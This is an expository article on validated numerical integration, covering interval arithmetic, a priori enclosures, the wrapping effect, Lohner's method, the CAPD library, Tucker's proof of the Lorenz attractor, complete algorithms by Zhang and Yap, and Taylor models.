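# Validated numerical integration: rigorous enclosures of continuous-time trajectories

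## What is a rigorous enclosure, and what does an ordinary simulation leave out?

Validated numerical integration computes sets that provably contain the solutions of a differential equation. Mathematicians use it in computer-assisted proofs about dynamical systems, and engineers use it to show that a controlled machine cannot enter a dangerous state. An ordinary simulator approximates the solution only at separate moments, usually closely, but without a guaranteed bound on the error.

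A rigorous enclosure and an ordinary simulation both start from an initial value problem, which consists of a differential equation y' = f(y), a starting state y(0) = y₀, and a time interval from 0 to T. The state y is a list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity, and f gives their rates of change. If f is Lipschitz, meaning that its value never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in y, the problem has exactly one solution. That solution rarely has a formula, so a program advances in time steps of length h. The simplest method, explicit Euler, follows the current slope for the whole step, so the new state is y + h·f(y).

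Two kinds of error enter at each step. Truncation error comes from replacing the curved solution with a finite formula. For explicit Euler, Taylor's theorem shows that this error equals, in each component, ½h² times the second derivative of the solution at some unknown moment within the step. Rounding error arises because the computer keeps only about sixteen significant digits of each result in the usual double-precision format. Shorter steps reduce truncation error but require more operations, so more rounding error can build up.

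### An oscillator that gains energy

A mass on a spring, in units where mass and stiffness both equal 1, obeys x' = v and v' = −x. The true motion follows a circle in the plane of x and v, and the energy ½(x² + v²) stays constant. One explicit Euler step of size h replaces x by x + hv and v by v − hx. When the new values are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, so the step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². In *Symplectic integration methods*, Roussel (2019) derives the general factor 1 + h²k/m for any mass m and stiffness k.

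With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step. After 1,000 steps, or about sixteen swings, it has been multiplied by 1.01^1000, or roughly 21,000, and the mass swings 145 times as wide as it should. With a step of 0.01, the energy still grows by a factor of 2.7 over the same stretch of time.

Implicit Euler, which uses the slope at the end of the step, divides the energy by 1 + h² each time, so the simulated swing dies away. In the semi-implicit variant, which Roussel also describes, the program updates x first and uses the new x to update v. On this oscillator at h = 0.1, for a mass released from rest, the energy then varies but stays within about 5% of the right value indefinitely. An adaptive Runge-Kutta solver, a higher-order method that adjusts its step length automatically, also loses energy. Harvey Mudd College's *Differential Equations* runs one on the oscillator at a tolerance of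 one in a million, and the energy drifts steadily downward. A tighter tolerance reduces the drift but does not eliminate it.

Such errors matter more when an optimizer searches for plans that do well in the simulator. Suppose the score depends on the speed of the mass, and explicit Euler computes the motion. Letting the spring swing then scores well, because the simulated mass gains energy that the equations do not give it. Or suppose x must never fall below −0.9, and the mass starts at rest at x = 1. The true solution reaches −1 after half a swing, but implicit Euler with h = 0.1 reaches only about −0.86, so a plan that breaks the rule passes the check. Both are constructed examples of a discretization exploit, which is behaviour that scores well or appears safe only because the simulator advances time in finite steps. The optimizer needs no intention or knowledge of numerical analysis to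 find such an exploit, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep plans that benefit from the simulator's errors.

### Why an error estimate is not a bound

Modern solvers monitor their own errors, but a stricter tolerance would not guarantee an accurate solution for the oscillator. Shampine (2004) notes in *Error Estimation and Control for ODEs* that the popular codes control only the local error, although users generally assume they control the true error, the distance between the computed value and the solution of the original problem. The local error is the error that one step would add if the value at its start were exact. The true error after a step also includes the errors already present, as changed by the equation over that step. A strongly stable equation damps those errors and an unstable one amplifies them, and a solver that integrates once from start to finish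 cannot determine in advance which will happen. A reply in *Trying to understand error control*, a thread on the user list of the SUNDIALS solver library, likewise explains that the tolerances a user sets do not specify the accuracy of the whole solution.

Even the local error is only an estimate. The usual technique takes each step with two formulas, one of higher order than the other, and treats the difference between the results as the error of the lower-order one. This estimate becomes accurate as the step shrinks towards zero, but at any actual step length it omits a term that the solver does not bound. If both formulas miss the same feature of the solution, they can agree closely and both be wrong. Shampine cites a simple problem on which a production-grade code returned identical answers for every tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and another on which tightening the tolerance from 10⁻⁴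 to 10⁻⁵ made the largest error eight times worse. He still recommends solving a problem twice as a spot check, which is sensible for most engineering. The check gives less assurance when an optimizer is involved, because its search may lead to exactly the cases where the estimate fails.

A rigorous method instead bounds this truncation term. If the oscillator starts at x = 1, v = 0, one Euler step of 0.1 gives x = 1 and v = −0.1. The error in x is ½h² times the second derivative of x at some unknown moment during the step, and that derivative equals −x. Since the true x always stays between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.005. So x(0.1) lies between 0.995 and 1.005, and by the same reasoning v(0.1) lies between −0.105 and −0.095. The true values are 0.99500, which is only just inside its interval, and −0.09983. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot (2016), in *Validated Explicit and Implicit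 Runge-Kutta Methods*, give this construction for a general equation, adding to the Euler formula the truncation term evaluated over a box that contains the solution throughout the step. In this example, conservation of energy provides the box, since it keeps x and v between −1 and 1. For an unfamiliar equation, a program must first prove that some coarse box contains the solution.

An ordinary solver also does not check that a solution exists. Consider x' = x² with x(0) = 1. Its solution, 1/(1 − t), tends to infinity as t approaches 1. Explicit Euler with h = 0.1 still gives about 6.1 at t = 1 and 9.9 one step later, although the solution no longer exists at either time. The guarantee of a solution fails because x² is not Lipschitz over the whole line. *Validated solutions of initial value problems for ordinary differential equations*, by Nedialkov, Jackson and Corliss, lists two advantages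 of validated methods: if a method returns an answer, a unique solution is guaranteed to exist, and the computed set is guaranteed to contain it.

### Arithmetic on intervals

Bounds like those for the oscillator take a few lines by hand, but a program that produces thousands of them needs arithmetic that works on ranges. Interval arithmetic replaces each number by an interval [a, b] that contains it, and defines each operation so that the result contains every value the operation could produce. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their difference is [a − d, b − c], because the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. For a product, the program computes the four products of endpoints and uses the smallest and largest as the endpoints of the result.

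A computer has to round the endpoints too, and ordinary rounding could move one of them inwards past the true value. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up. With three decimals, one third becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The standard for floating-point arithmetic provides both rounding directions, so the interval can cover rounding error as well as the other errors, though it becomes slightly wider.

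A larger source of overestimation is that interval arithmetic does not keep track of how quantities depend on one another. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. This is called the dependency problem, and Makino and Berz, in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations and the Lorenz System*, attribute most of the overestimation in interval arithmetic to this loss of information.

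If the expression can be rewritten so that each variable appears only once, the problem disappears. Otherwise the overestimate compounds with each time step. For example, the solutions of x' = −x all shrink towards zero. Applying an Euler step of 0.1 to the interval [1, 2] gives [1, 2] − [0.1, 0.2] = [0.8, 1.9] if the step is written as x − 0.1x, and [0.9, 1.8] if it is written as 0.9x. The first form multiplies the width by 1.1 at every step and the second by 0.9, so after a hundred steps the first interval is nearly 14,000 wide and the second is narrower than a ten-thousandth. Both contain every value that the Euler formula can produce from [1, 2], but the first is too wide to be useful. In two or more dimensions, enclosing a rotated or bent set in a box adds a further overestimate, called the wrapping effect.

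### Enclosures and the two verdicts

An enclosure is a computed set, with a proof that it contains every true solution of the stated equations at a given time or over an interval of time. In *Validated simulation of ODEs*, Alexandre dit Sandretto (2020) contrasts ordinary integration, which looks for values approximately equal to the solution at each grid time, with validated integration, which looks for boxes that contain the solution. The starting state may also be a box, to allow for uncertainty about where the system begins.

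The target of the computation is the reachable set. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines it as all the states that the system can reach from any state in the initial set, under any admissible disturbance, either at one time t or at some time in the interval from 0 to T. The paper also notes that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. A flowpipe is an over-approximation made of a sequence of enclosures, one per time step, each valid for its whole step, that together cover the interval from 0 to T.

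The verdict is "safe" if the flowpipe does not touch the forbidden states, because then no true solution enters them. Otherwise the verdict is "not proved" rather than "unsafe", because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no solution reaches. Suppose the oscillator starts at rest at x = 1 and the forbidden states begin at x = 1.02. This system is safe, and a flowpipe that extends to 1.01 proves it, but one that extends to 1.05 gives "not proved". Proving "unsafe" requires more than an overlap, such as an enclosure that lies entirely inside the forbidden region at some moment.

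A method is sound if its "safe" verdict is never wrong about the equations it was given, however often it fails to give a verdict. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a program that answered "not proved" to every question would be sound. Many failures to reach a verdict are due to conservatism, the amount by which an enclosure exceeds the states actually reachable. According to Althoff and colleagues, shorter time steps and smaller pieces of the initial set can in principle make the approximation as precise as desired. In practice, the computation this requires limits the technique. Soundness is also easy to lose through one weak component. Fazal and Neumaier, in *Error bounds for initial value problems by optimization*, develop rigorous theory for ellipsoidal error bounds, but they state that the bounds from their experiments are not fully rigorous because their prototype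 solves the underlying optimization problems by a heuristic search.

A flowpipe's guarantee applies only to the equations used to compute it. Those equations are a world model, the mathematical description of the environment against which someone checks a plan or a controller. If the model omits friction, for example, the proof covers only a machine without friction.

The flowpipe must cover whole time intervals because a trajectory can enter and leave an unsafe region between grid times. An object moving at 30 metres per second with a step of 0.01 seconds advances 0.3 metres between samples, so a simulator that tests for collisions only at grid times can miss a barrier 0.1 metres thick. Smaller errors of this sort arise on any curved path. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to form the smallest convex set around the sets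 at two successive grid times and then bloat it, pushing its faces outward far enough to contain every path that curves out between samples. For the oscillator at h = 0.1, the arc bulges past the straight chord by about 0.00125. Without bloating, the computed set would miss these true states and could not be used to prove safety.

The initial states need the same treatment. Each simulation covers one starting state and one history of disturbances, and there are uncountably many of both. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* compares the set-based computation to running all the simulations at once, advancing the whole front of reachable states one step at a time. Simulating only the extreme starting points can miss reachable states. For example, suppose x stays constant while y' = 1 − x², with x anywhere from −1 to 1 and y starting at 0. If x is −1 or 1, y stays at 0,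 but if x is 0, y reaches 1 in one unit of time. Simulating only the two ends would miss that y can enter a forbidden zone above 0.5, although a search over starting states would find this quickly.

### From interval analysis to reachability tools

Ramon Moore laid the foundations in the 1960s and published *Interval Analysis* in 1966. Fazal and Neumaier credit him with the first discussion of interval bounds for differential equations and with a program to compute them. In the 1980s Rudolf Lohner introduced the two-stage step that most later packages share, which first proves that a coarse box contains the solution throughout the step and then computes a tight box for its end. His program AWA also replaced Moore's simple choice of coordinates with one based on QR factorization, a standard matrix decomposition, which made the method numerically more stable. In the 1990s Martin Berz and Kyoko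 Makino developed Taylor models, which carry polynomials in the initial state instead of plain intervals, and implemented them in the beam-physics code COSY INFINITY. Nedialkov's solver *VNODE-LP* continued the interval approach and tries to prove that a unique solution exists before bounding it. A second tradition came from computer science, where researchers had worked since the early 1980s on model checking, the automatic proof that a system with discrete states meets its requirements. Althoff and colleagues recount that work on extending it to continuous and hybrid systems grew during the 1990s. A hybrid system follows differential equations within modes and jumps between modes when a condition holds. The first tools able to handle nontrivial continuous dynamics, CheckMate and d/dt, came out in the early 2000s. The number of tools then grew quickly, and Ábrahám's list in *Hybrid Systems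 Reachability Analysis* includes SpaceEx (2011), Ariadne (2012), Flow* (2013), CORA (2015) and dReach (2015), a reachability tool built on the solver dReal.

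## How do interval methods prove where a solution goes?

Lohner's two-stage step begins with an a priori enclosure, a coarse box that contains the solution throughout the step. A program has to find this box before it has computed the solution, so it guesses one and tests the guess. The test uses the integral form of the differential equation.

### Testing a guessed box

A curve x solves x' = f(x) from the starting state x₀ exactly when

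x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

for every t in the step. The right-hand side makes sense for any continuous curve u, whether or not u is a solution. The Picard operator T turns u into the curve

(Tu)(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(u(s)) ds,

and a solution is a curve that T leaves unchanged, a fixed point of T.

Let X₀ be the box of starting states, h the length of the step and B the guessed box. Write f(B) for a box, computed in interval arithmetic, that contains every value of f on B. The test is whether

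X₀ + [0, h]·f(B) ⊆ B,

where [0, h]·f(B) contains every product of a number between 0 and h with a member of f(B). If the inclusion holds, then exactly one solution starts from each state in X₀, lasts for the whole step and never leaves B. Alexandre dit Sandretto gives the test in this form. It looks circular, because bounding f over B seems to assume that the solution stays in B.

The proof avoids circularity by working with all continuous curves in B rather than with the solution. If such a curve u stays in B, the values f(u(s)) lie in the box f(B), and so does their average from time 0 to t, because a box is convex. Their integral is t times this average, so it lies in [0, h]·f(B). The inclusion then implies that the new curve Tu also stays in B, so T maps curves in B to curves in B.

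Suppose f is Lipschitz on B with constant L, and two curves in B are never more than d apart. After one application of T they are at most d·Lt apart at time t, after two at most d·(Lt)²/2, and after k at most d·(Lt)ᵏ/k!. The factorial eventually outgrows the power, so under repeated application all the curves converge to a single one, which by Banach's fixed-point theorem is the only fixed point of T in B. No second solution can branch off and leave B, because a Lipschitz equation never has two solutions through the same state.

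The Lipschitz condition has to hold only on the box, so x' = x² qualifies even though x² is not Lipschitz over the whole line. Continuity alone does not guarantee a unique solution. For x' = 2√|x| starting at 0, the box [−1, 1] passes with h = 1/2, yet x = 0 and x = t² are both solutions. The theorem does not cover a right-hand side that jumps, such as a contact force that switches on at first touch. A program can handle unknown constants by treating each one as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.

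### A limit on the step

Take x' = x² with starting states X₀ = [1, 5/4], a step of h = 1/8 and the guess B = [1, 1.6]. Squaring gives f(B) = [1, 2.56]. Multiplying by [0, 1/8] gives [0, 0.32], and adding X₀ gives [1, 1.57], which lies in B, so the test passes. The true solutions get no higher than about 1.48 during the step, so the box is valid but wider than necessary.

A program can find such a box by starting from X₀ and applying the left-hand side of the test repeatedly. Here the upper end rises from 1.25 to 1.445, 1.511 and 1.535, and approaches 1.5505 without reaching it, so the program must also widen the box slightly to get past that value. The algorithm that Alexandre dit Sandretto describes halves the step and starts again if it hasn't succeeded after about as many attempts as there are state variables. After a success, it rescales the next step according to the ratio of the tolerance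 to the local error, which allows steps to grow again after they have been halved.

Halving the step is sometimes unavoidable. If b is the upper end of B, then f(B) reaches at least b², so a box can pass only if 5/4 + hb² ≤ b. The quadratic hb² − b + 5/4 has a real root only when 1 − 5h ≥ 0, so no box passes when h is above 1/5. Yet every solution from X₀ exists until t = 4/5, when the one that started at 5/4 goes to infinity. The test fails because it bounds the solution as if it climbed at the steepest slope in B for the whole step. At h = 1/5, the only upper end that works is 2.5, while the largest value any solution reaches during the step is 1.67.

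Well-behaved equations are subject to the same limit. For x' = −λx, a similar calculation shows that no box passes the test once the step size h exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 1000, the steps cannot be longer than a thousandth of a time unit, even after the solution has decayed almost to zero and an ordinary implicit solver would take long steps.

High-order enclosures relax the limit by using more of the Taylor expansion in time. Let f^[i](x) be the coefficient of tⁱ in the expansion of the solution that starts at x, so that f^[0](x) = x and f^[1](x) = f(x). The order-k test is

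X₀ + [0, h]·f^[1](X₀) + … + [0, h]ᵏ⁻¹·f^[k−1](X₀) + [0, h]ᵏ·f^[k](B) ⊆ B.

With k = 1 this is the earlier test. At higher orders the guessed box appears only in the last term, which carries the small factor hᵏ. Suppose the left-hand side lies in B without touching its boundary. If a solution reached the boundary, it would have stayed in B until the first moment it did so, and Taylor's theorem would place it at that moment in the left-hand side, which is a contradiction. The solution therefore cannot reach the boundary. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, state a version in which only the starting box has to lie clear of the boundary. Higher orders require a smoother f, with k continuous derivatives.

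For x' = x² the coefficients are f^[i](x) = xⁱ⁺¹, and the earlier calculation still applies. Order 2 allows steps up to about 0.237, and order 20 up to about 0.36. No order allows a step longer than 0.4, half the time for which all the solutions exist.

Zhang and Yap also use the test to choose the step. The program widens the Taylor sum by a margin ε, bounds the k-th coefficient over the widened set by a number M, and takes h = (ε/M)^(1/k). At order 20, a million-fold increase in M only halves the step. M depends on the trial step used to compute the set, so the program keeps halving the trial step until it is no longer than the h given by the formula. In their experiments, this search produced steps at least 38 times as long as those from a single application of the formula, and in some cases more than 10¹⁴ times as long. The largest ratios come from trials with a starting guess of 10 time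 units, which is a very poor start for the single application.

### The second phase

Once B has passed, it can bound the remainder of a Taylor step. Taylor's theorem with Lagrange's form of the remainder places the solution at time h in

X₁ = X₀ + h·f^[1](X₀) + … + hᵏ⁻¹·f^[k−1](X₀) + hᵏ·f^[k](B).

With k = 2 this is the Euler step with its truncation term, as in the earlier bound for the oscillator.

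In the example with h = 1/8, the true solutions end the step between 1.1428 and 1.4815. The a priori box gives the looser bound [1, 1.6]. A Taylor step with k = 2 gives [1.1406, 1.5094], and k = 3 gives [1.1425, 1.4887]. At k = 20 the remainder is at most 1.6 × 0.2²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so truncation error is negligible and the width of the result comes almost entirely from the width of the starting box.

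High orders are practical because automatic differentiation computes the Taylor coefficients one after another by arithmetic on truncated series, without writing out the derivatives as formulas. For x' = x², the coefficient that follows c₀, …, cᵢ is (c₀cᵢ + c₁cᵢ₋₁ + … + cᵢc₀)/(i + 1). Replacing h with [0, h] in the Taylor step gives an enclosure for the whole step that is usually tighter than B and can be used in a flowpipe.

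### Why boxes grow when nothing else does

A small truncation error does not guarantee a narrow enclosure after many steps. The oscillator x' = v, v' = −x isolates the remaining problem, because its solution over one step has an exact formula:

x(h) = x cos h + v sin h,  v(h) = −x sin h + v cos h.

Each step turns every state through the angle h around the origin. Suppose the states start in a square of half-width r with sides parallel to the axes. After the step, they fill the same square tilted by h. The smallest upright box around the tilted square has half-width r(cos h + sin h). If the program keeps only this box, its corners contain states that no solution reaches, and the next step carries them along with the states that solutions do reach.

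With h = 0.1, the factor is 1.0948 per step. A full turn takes about 63 steps, after which the true square is back where it started and the box is 297 times as wide. After two turns, the box is about 88,000 times as wide. This growth, called the wrapping effect, involves no truncation or rounding error, so neither a higher-order method nor more digits would reduce it.

Shorter steps make the box grow slightly more per turn. Each step adds less, but there are more of them, and the growth factor per turn, (cos h + sin h)^(2π/h), rises towards e^(2π), about 535, as h tends to zero. Long steps can help on this particular equation, since a quarter turn maps an upright square to an upright square. Alexandre dit Sandretto illustrates the effect with starting states in [−1, 1] × [10, 11], drawn at every eighth of a turn. If a program encloses the states in a new upright box at each of those moments,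 its box is 6 by 6 after half a turn, while the true set is a 2 by 1 rectangle.

### Keeping more than a box

Nedialkov and colleagues review five algorithms for the second phase that aim to contain this growth. The usual starting point is the mean-value form. Let m be the midpoint of X₀, let P be the Taylor polynomial without its remainder, and let A be an interval matrix that contains the derivative of P with respect to the starting state everywhere in X₀. Then

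X₁ = P(m) + A·(X₀ − m) + hᵏ·f^[k](B).

The mean-value form tracks, to first order, how the result depends on the starting state, which removes much of the dependency problem. For example, the Euler step x − 0.1x no longer needs rewriting by hand as 0.9x, because its derivative is 0.9 in either form. On the oscillator, adding the Taylor terms separately multiplies the width by 1 + h + h²/2 + … = eʰ per step, or 535 per turn at every step length. The mean-value form collects those terms into cos h and sin h, which reduces the factor to 297 per turn at h = 0.1. Wrapping remains because the result is still an upright box.

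Storing the set as a parallelepiped, or slanted box, avoids this growth. The program represents the set as all points m + C·r, where r ranges over a fixed box and the columns of the matrix C are the edges of the slanted box. Each step multiplies C by the derivative matrix. If the step is linear, as it is for the oscillator, the slanted box turns with the solutions and grows only by the small error each step adds.

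Those small errors can produce large uncertainties when the edges become nearly parallel. Suppose every step doubles x and halves v, and the first edges point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). After ten steps, both edges point almost exactly along the x-axis. The program has to cover each new error, a tiny box with sides along the axes, with a scaled copy of this thin parallelogram. To extend ε vertically, the copy must extend about a million times ε horizontally. After 25 steps the factor is about 10¹⁵, and a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ becomes an uncertainty of about a tenth.

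Lohner's method prevents this by keeping the edges perpendicular. It applies a QR factorization to the matrix of slanted edges that the step produces, writing it as Q·R, where Q has perpendicular unit columns and R is triangular. The program then stores the set as a box whose sides follow the columns of Q. In two dimensions, covering an upright square of errors with a tilted rectangle at most doubles its extent in either coordinate, whatever the tilt. For the oscillator, the edges are already perpendicular after each step, so the method adds no wrapping. The rotation takes on the order of n³ operations for n state variables, as Alexandre dit Sandretto notes.

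When a step shears the box into a slanted parallelogram, covering it with a rectangle adds area, and the amount depends on which edge the rectangle is aligned with. If the edges have lengths 100 and 1 and meet at 45 degrees, a rectangle aligned with the long edge has 0.7% more area than the parallelogram, while one aligned with the short edge has about 72 times the parallelogram's area. Implementations therefore sort the edges by length before factorizing.

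All these shapes have flat sides, and a nonlinear equation bends them. In the earlier system, x stays constant while y' = 1 − x². If x lies in [−1, 1] and y starts at 0, the states after one time unit lie on an arc with y between 0 and 1. The derivative of y with respect to x ranges over [−2, 2], so the mean-value form gives 1 + [−2, 2]·[−1, 1] = [−1, 3], which is four times as wide as the true range. Plain interval evaluation happens to be exact here, and a program may intersect the two results. If x starts in [−1/2, 1/2] instead, the mean-value form gives [0.5, 1.5], while the true range is [0.75, 1]. Halving the starting set therefore cuts the excess width from 3 to 0.75. But halving a box along each of n directions produces 2ⁿ pieces, and each needs its own run. Taylor models avoid some of this splitting because their polynomials can represent curved sets.

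The program can also use known physical laws to trim the set. If energy is conserved, for example, it can discard every part of an enclosure that has the wrong energy. Alexandre dit Sandretto recommends this for the coarse box but warns against it for a tight enclosure stored as a slanted shape, because the intersection no longer has the right form and the program loses the dependencies it was keeping.

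### CAPD and proofs about dynamics

The CAPD (Computer Assisted Proofs in Dynamics) library builds on Lohner's method. Marian Mrozek started the library in the early 1990s to prove that the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, has chaotic solutions. Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues (2020) recall in *CAPD::DynSys* that its first integrator was slow and inefficient, and that Lohner's algorithm replaced it around 2000. VNODE-LP also implements Lohner's method.

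CAPD's standard set, the doubleton, is a sum of three parts, x + C·r₀ + Q·q. The point x is the centre. The box r₀ describes the initial uncertainty, and C carries it along as a parallelepiped. The box q collects the errors added at each step, including those from truncation, rounding and nonlinearity, and Q orients this box along nearly perpendicular directions, as in Lohner's method. Because new errors never have to fit into the parallelepiped C·r₀, it can become thin without harm. A tripleton stores the accumulated errors both as a parallelepiped and as a rotated box, and uses the intersection of the two. Kapela and colleagues describe these shapes as a compromise between plain boxes, which overestimate badly, and curved sets, which require rapidly more computation as the dimension grows.

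CAPD encloses both the states and their derivatives with respect to the initial conditions. The matrix V(t) of first derivatives satisfies the differential equation V' = J(x(t))·V, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. CAPD integrates this equation together with the original one. The first derivatives show whether nearby solutions approach each other or separate, and in which directions. Higher derivatives matter in proofs about bifurcations, where the pattern of solutions changes as a parameter varies.

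CAPD also computes Poincaré maps. A user chooses a surface in the state space, and the map sends each point on it to the place where the solution starting there next crosses the surface. Different starting points return at different times, so a rigorous program has to enclose the range of crossing times and check that every solution passes through the surface rather than grazing it. Kapela and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other rigorous integration library that supported these maps directly.

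With such a map, a program can prove how solutions behave for all time by following each one for only one circuit. If the map sends a disc-shaped piece of the surface into itself, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some point in it returns to where it started, and the solution through that point repeats forever. For a safety question, showing that a region returns into itself proves that solutions starting there stay within the computed enclosures indefinitely.

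Mathematicians have used CAPD to prove the existence of periodic orbits in the Rössler system, another small chaotic model, and of choreographies in the N-body problem, in which several masses follow one another along the same closed curve under gravity. The choreography work used CAPD in 80 dimensions, which Kapela and colleagues cite as an example of a large case. Others have used it to prove Arnold diffusion, a slow drift between orbits, in a version of the three-body problem, and to bound reachable sets in robotics. The solver dReal calls CAPD to handle differential equations. Kapela and colleagues say CAPD performs well provided the initial set is not too big and the integration time is not very large.

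### The Lorenz attractor

Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists is the best-known result of this kind. In 1963, Edward Lorenz found that computed solutions of his equations settle onto a butterfly-shaped set and move around it unpredictably. Ordinary simulations could not rule out that the true solutions eventually fall into a long periodic cycle. Stephen Smale included the question in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Tucker announced a proof in 1999 and published it in full in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* in 2002.

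The proof uses the Poincaré map on a horizontal plane that solutions cross on each circuit. Tucker covered the relevant part of the plane with small rectangles and computed enclosures of their images, splitting any set that grew too large. The computation showed that the images fall back inside the covered region, so solutions are trapped. It also showed that the derivative of the map sends a narrow cone of directions into itself and stretches the vectors in it over repeated returns, so neighbouring solutions keep separating. This method fails near the origin, which is an equilibrium, because a solution can stay nearby for an arbitrarily long time. Tucker therefore changed coordinates in a small cube around the origin, with proved error bounds, to make the motion there simple enough to handle by formula.

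Tucker wrote his own program for the proof instead of using CAPD, and it used interval arithmetic with directed rounding. A formally verified solver has since certified the computations. Mischaikow, Mrozek and Szymczak had earlier used CAPD to prove that the Lorenz equations have chaotic solutions, but typical trajectories might never have followed those solutions. Tucker's result concerns the attractor itself and holds under small changes to the coefficients.

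The proof did not need to follow any one chaotic solution for a long time. The distance between two nearby Lorenz solutions grows on average by a factor of roughly e^(0.9t) over time t, so an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 in roughly 40 time units. This growth comes from the equations themselves, so an enclosure has to widen as the solutions inside it spread apart, even if a better set representation removes wrapping.

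### Algorithms that always finish

Any answer that CAPD, VNODE-LP or a similar program returns is correct, but nobody has proved that these programs always return one. The steps may shrink towards zero, or the enclosure may grow until no box passes the test. Zhang and Yap call such programs partially correct. Their own algorithm is complete, meaning that it halts with a correct output on every valid input. An input is valid if each starting state has exactly one solution up to the end time. The user has to guarantee this, because it is an open problem whether a program can check it.

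Zhang and Yap's 2025 algorithm takes a starting box and a width ε, and returns an enclosure of the final states that is narrower than ε. It may shrink the starting box to do this. The algorithm stores every step in a structure they call a scaffold, and if the last enclosure is too wide, it goes back and refines earlier steps. An ordinary solver only moves forward, so an enclosure that is too wide at an early step stays too wide.

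The proof that the program halts uses the logarithmic norm, a number μ such that the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most e^(μt) over time t. Unlike an ordinary matrix norm, μ can be negative, in which case the solutions approach each other. For the oscillator, μ is 0, so a disc of states never grows. For the equations x' = 7x, y' = y, μ is 7, so a bound based on μ allows y to spread as fast as x. Suppose the program takes m steps over one time unit, with an added error of at most Δ per step and a starting half-width r₀. The final half-width is then at most e^μ·(r₀ + mΔ). The program keeps halving Δ, and if necessary r₀, so this bound eventually falls below any target. To achieve a given Δ, the program uses Euler steps short enough that their path provably stays within a fixed distance of the solution.

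Zhang and Yap gave CAPD and VNODE-LP the starting boxes that their own program had chosen. All the programs used order 20. The table gives the largest half-width of each final enclosure, followed by the running time.

| Problem and time span | Zhang and Yap | CAPD | VNODE-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey, 1 unit | 0.16, 10 ms | 0.093, 0.43 ms | 0.088, 100 ms |
| Predator and prey, 5.5 units | 0.30, 404 ms | 0.16, 1.5 ms | 0.097, 382 ms |
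| Van der Pol oscillator, 1 unit | 0.28, 16 ms | 0.29, 0.49 ms | 2.4, 182 ms |
| Lorenz system, 1 unit | 0.15, 53 ms | 0.042, 1.9 ms | 0.042, 571 ms |

CAPD was between 23 and 270 times as fast as the complete algorithm on these problems, and its enclosures were usually tighter. The comparison favours CAPD somewhat because the complete algorithm's time includes the search for a suitable starting box. Zhang and Yap also attribute part of the running time to the error bounds that guarantee halting, which often don't narrow the result.

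The program in Zhang and Yap (2026), *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, splits the starting box instead of shrinking it. It returns a collection of small boxes that together contain all the final states and extend at most ε beyond them in each coordinate. Zhang and Yap know of no other solver that guarantees both containment and a limit on the excess. Over one time unit, the bound on the number of pieces is of order (2w·e^μ/ε)ⁿ, where w is the width of the starting box and n is the number of state variables. With w = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and μ = 1, the bound is about 12,000 pieces in two dimensions and more than 10¹² in six.

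A variant covers only the boundary of the final set and then fills in the interior. This works because solutions depend continuously on where they start and never merge, so states that start inside the box end up inside the image of its surface. The program therefore propagates only the box's faces, which have one dimension fewer than the box. This was much faster in two dimensions, but identifying the region to fill is harder in higher dimensions.

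In this paper, by contrast, the smallest box around the complete algorithm's output was tighter than the boxes from CAPD and VNODE-LP in all but one entry, and the advantage grew with the time span. However, the complete algorithm had split the starting box, while the other solvers apparently propagated it whole. The result is stronger evidence for splitting than for a better method of integration, since a user could also run CAPD on the pieces.

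*Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) replaces the Euler steps in the error bound with higher-order Taylor steps. On the predator-prey problem over two time units, with ε = 0.01, the program produced 1,024 boxes in 7 seconds with these bounds and took 19 seconds without them. Zhang and Yap write that their algorithm often performs better than incomplete ones, but the earlier timings against CAPD do not support this for a single starting box. The halting proof assumes that the algorithm can use as many digits as it needs, whereas the 2025 program and the one for covers both run in machine precision, which limits how small an ε they can reach.

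## What do Taylor models add, and how does Flow* use them?

When an equation bends a large set of states, the slanted boxes used by CAPD and VNODE-LP must either include extra space or be replaced by many smaller boxes. A Taylor model can follow the bend because it expresses each final state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's error.

### Arithmetic with a polynomial and a remainder

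A Taylor model of order n for a function f is a polynomial p of degree at most n together with an interval I, called the remainder, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a stated domain. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives two order-2 examples on the domain from −ln 2 to ln 2, or about ±0.693. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 with remainder [−0.112, 0.112] is a model of eˣ, and 1 − x²/2 with remainder [0, 0.010] is a model of cos x.

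Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, define the operations. Let B(q) be an interval that contains every value of a polynomial q on the domain. Addition works separately on the two parts:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).

A product of two polynomials can exceed order n, so multiplication moves the excess terms into the remainder. If q is the part of p₁p₂ above order n, then

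(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂ − q, B(q) + B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂).

Integration over time raises the degree by one. The program therefore takes out the terms of degree n first, now calling those q, and integrates the rest exactly:

∫₀ᵗ (p, I) ds = (∫₀ᵗ (p − q) ds, (B(q) + I)·B(t)).

The program bounds the range of a model by computing B(p) + I. COSY INFINITY stores the coefficients as ordinary floating-point numbers and adds their rounding errors to the remainder.

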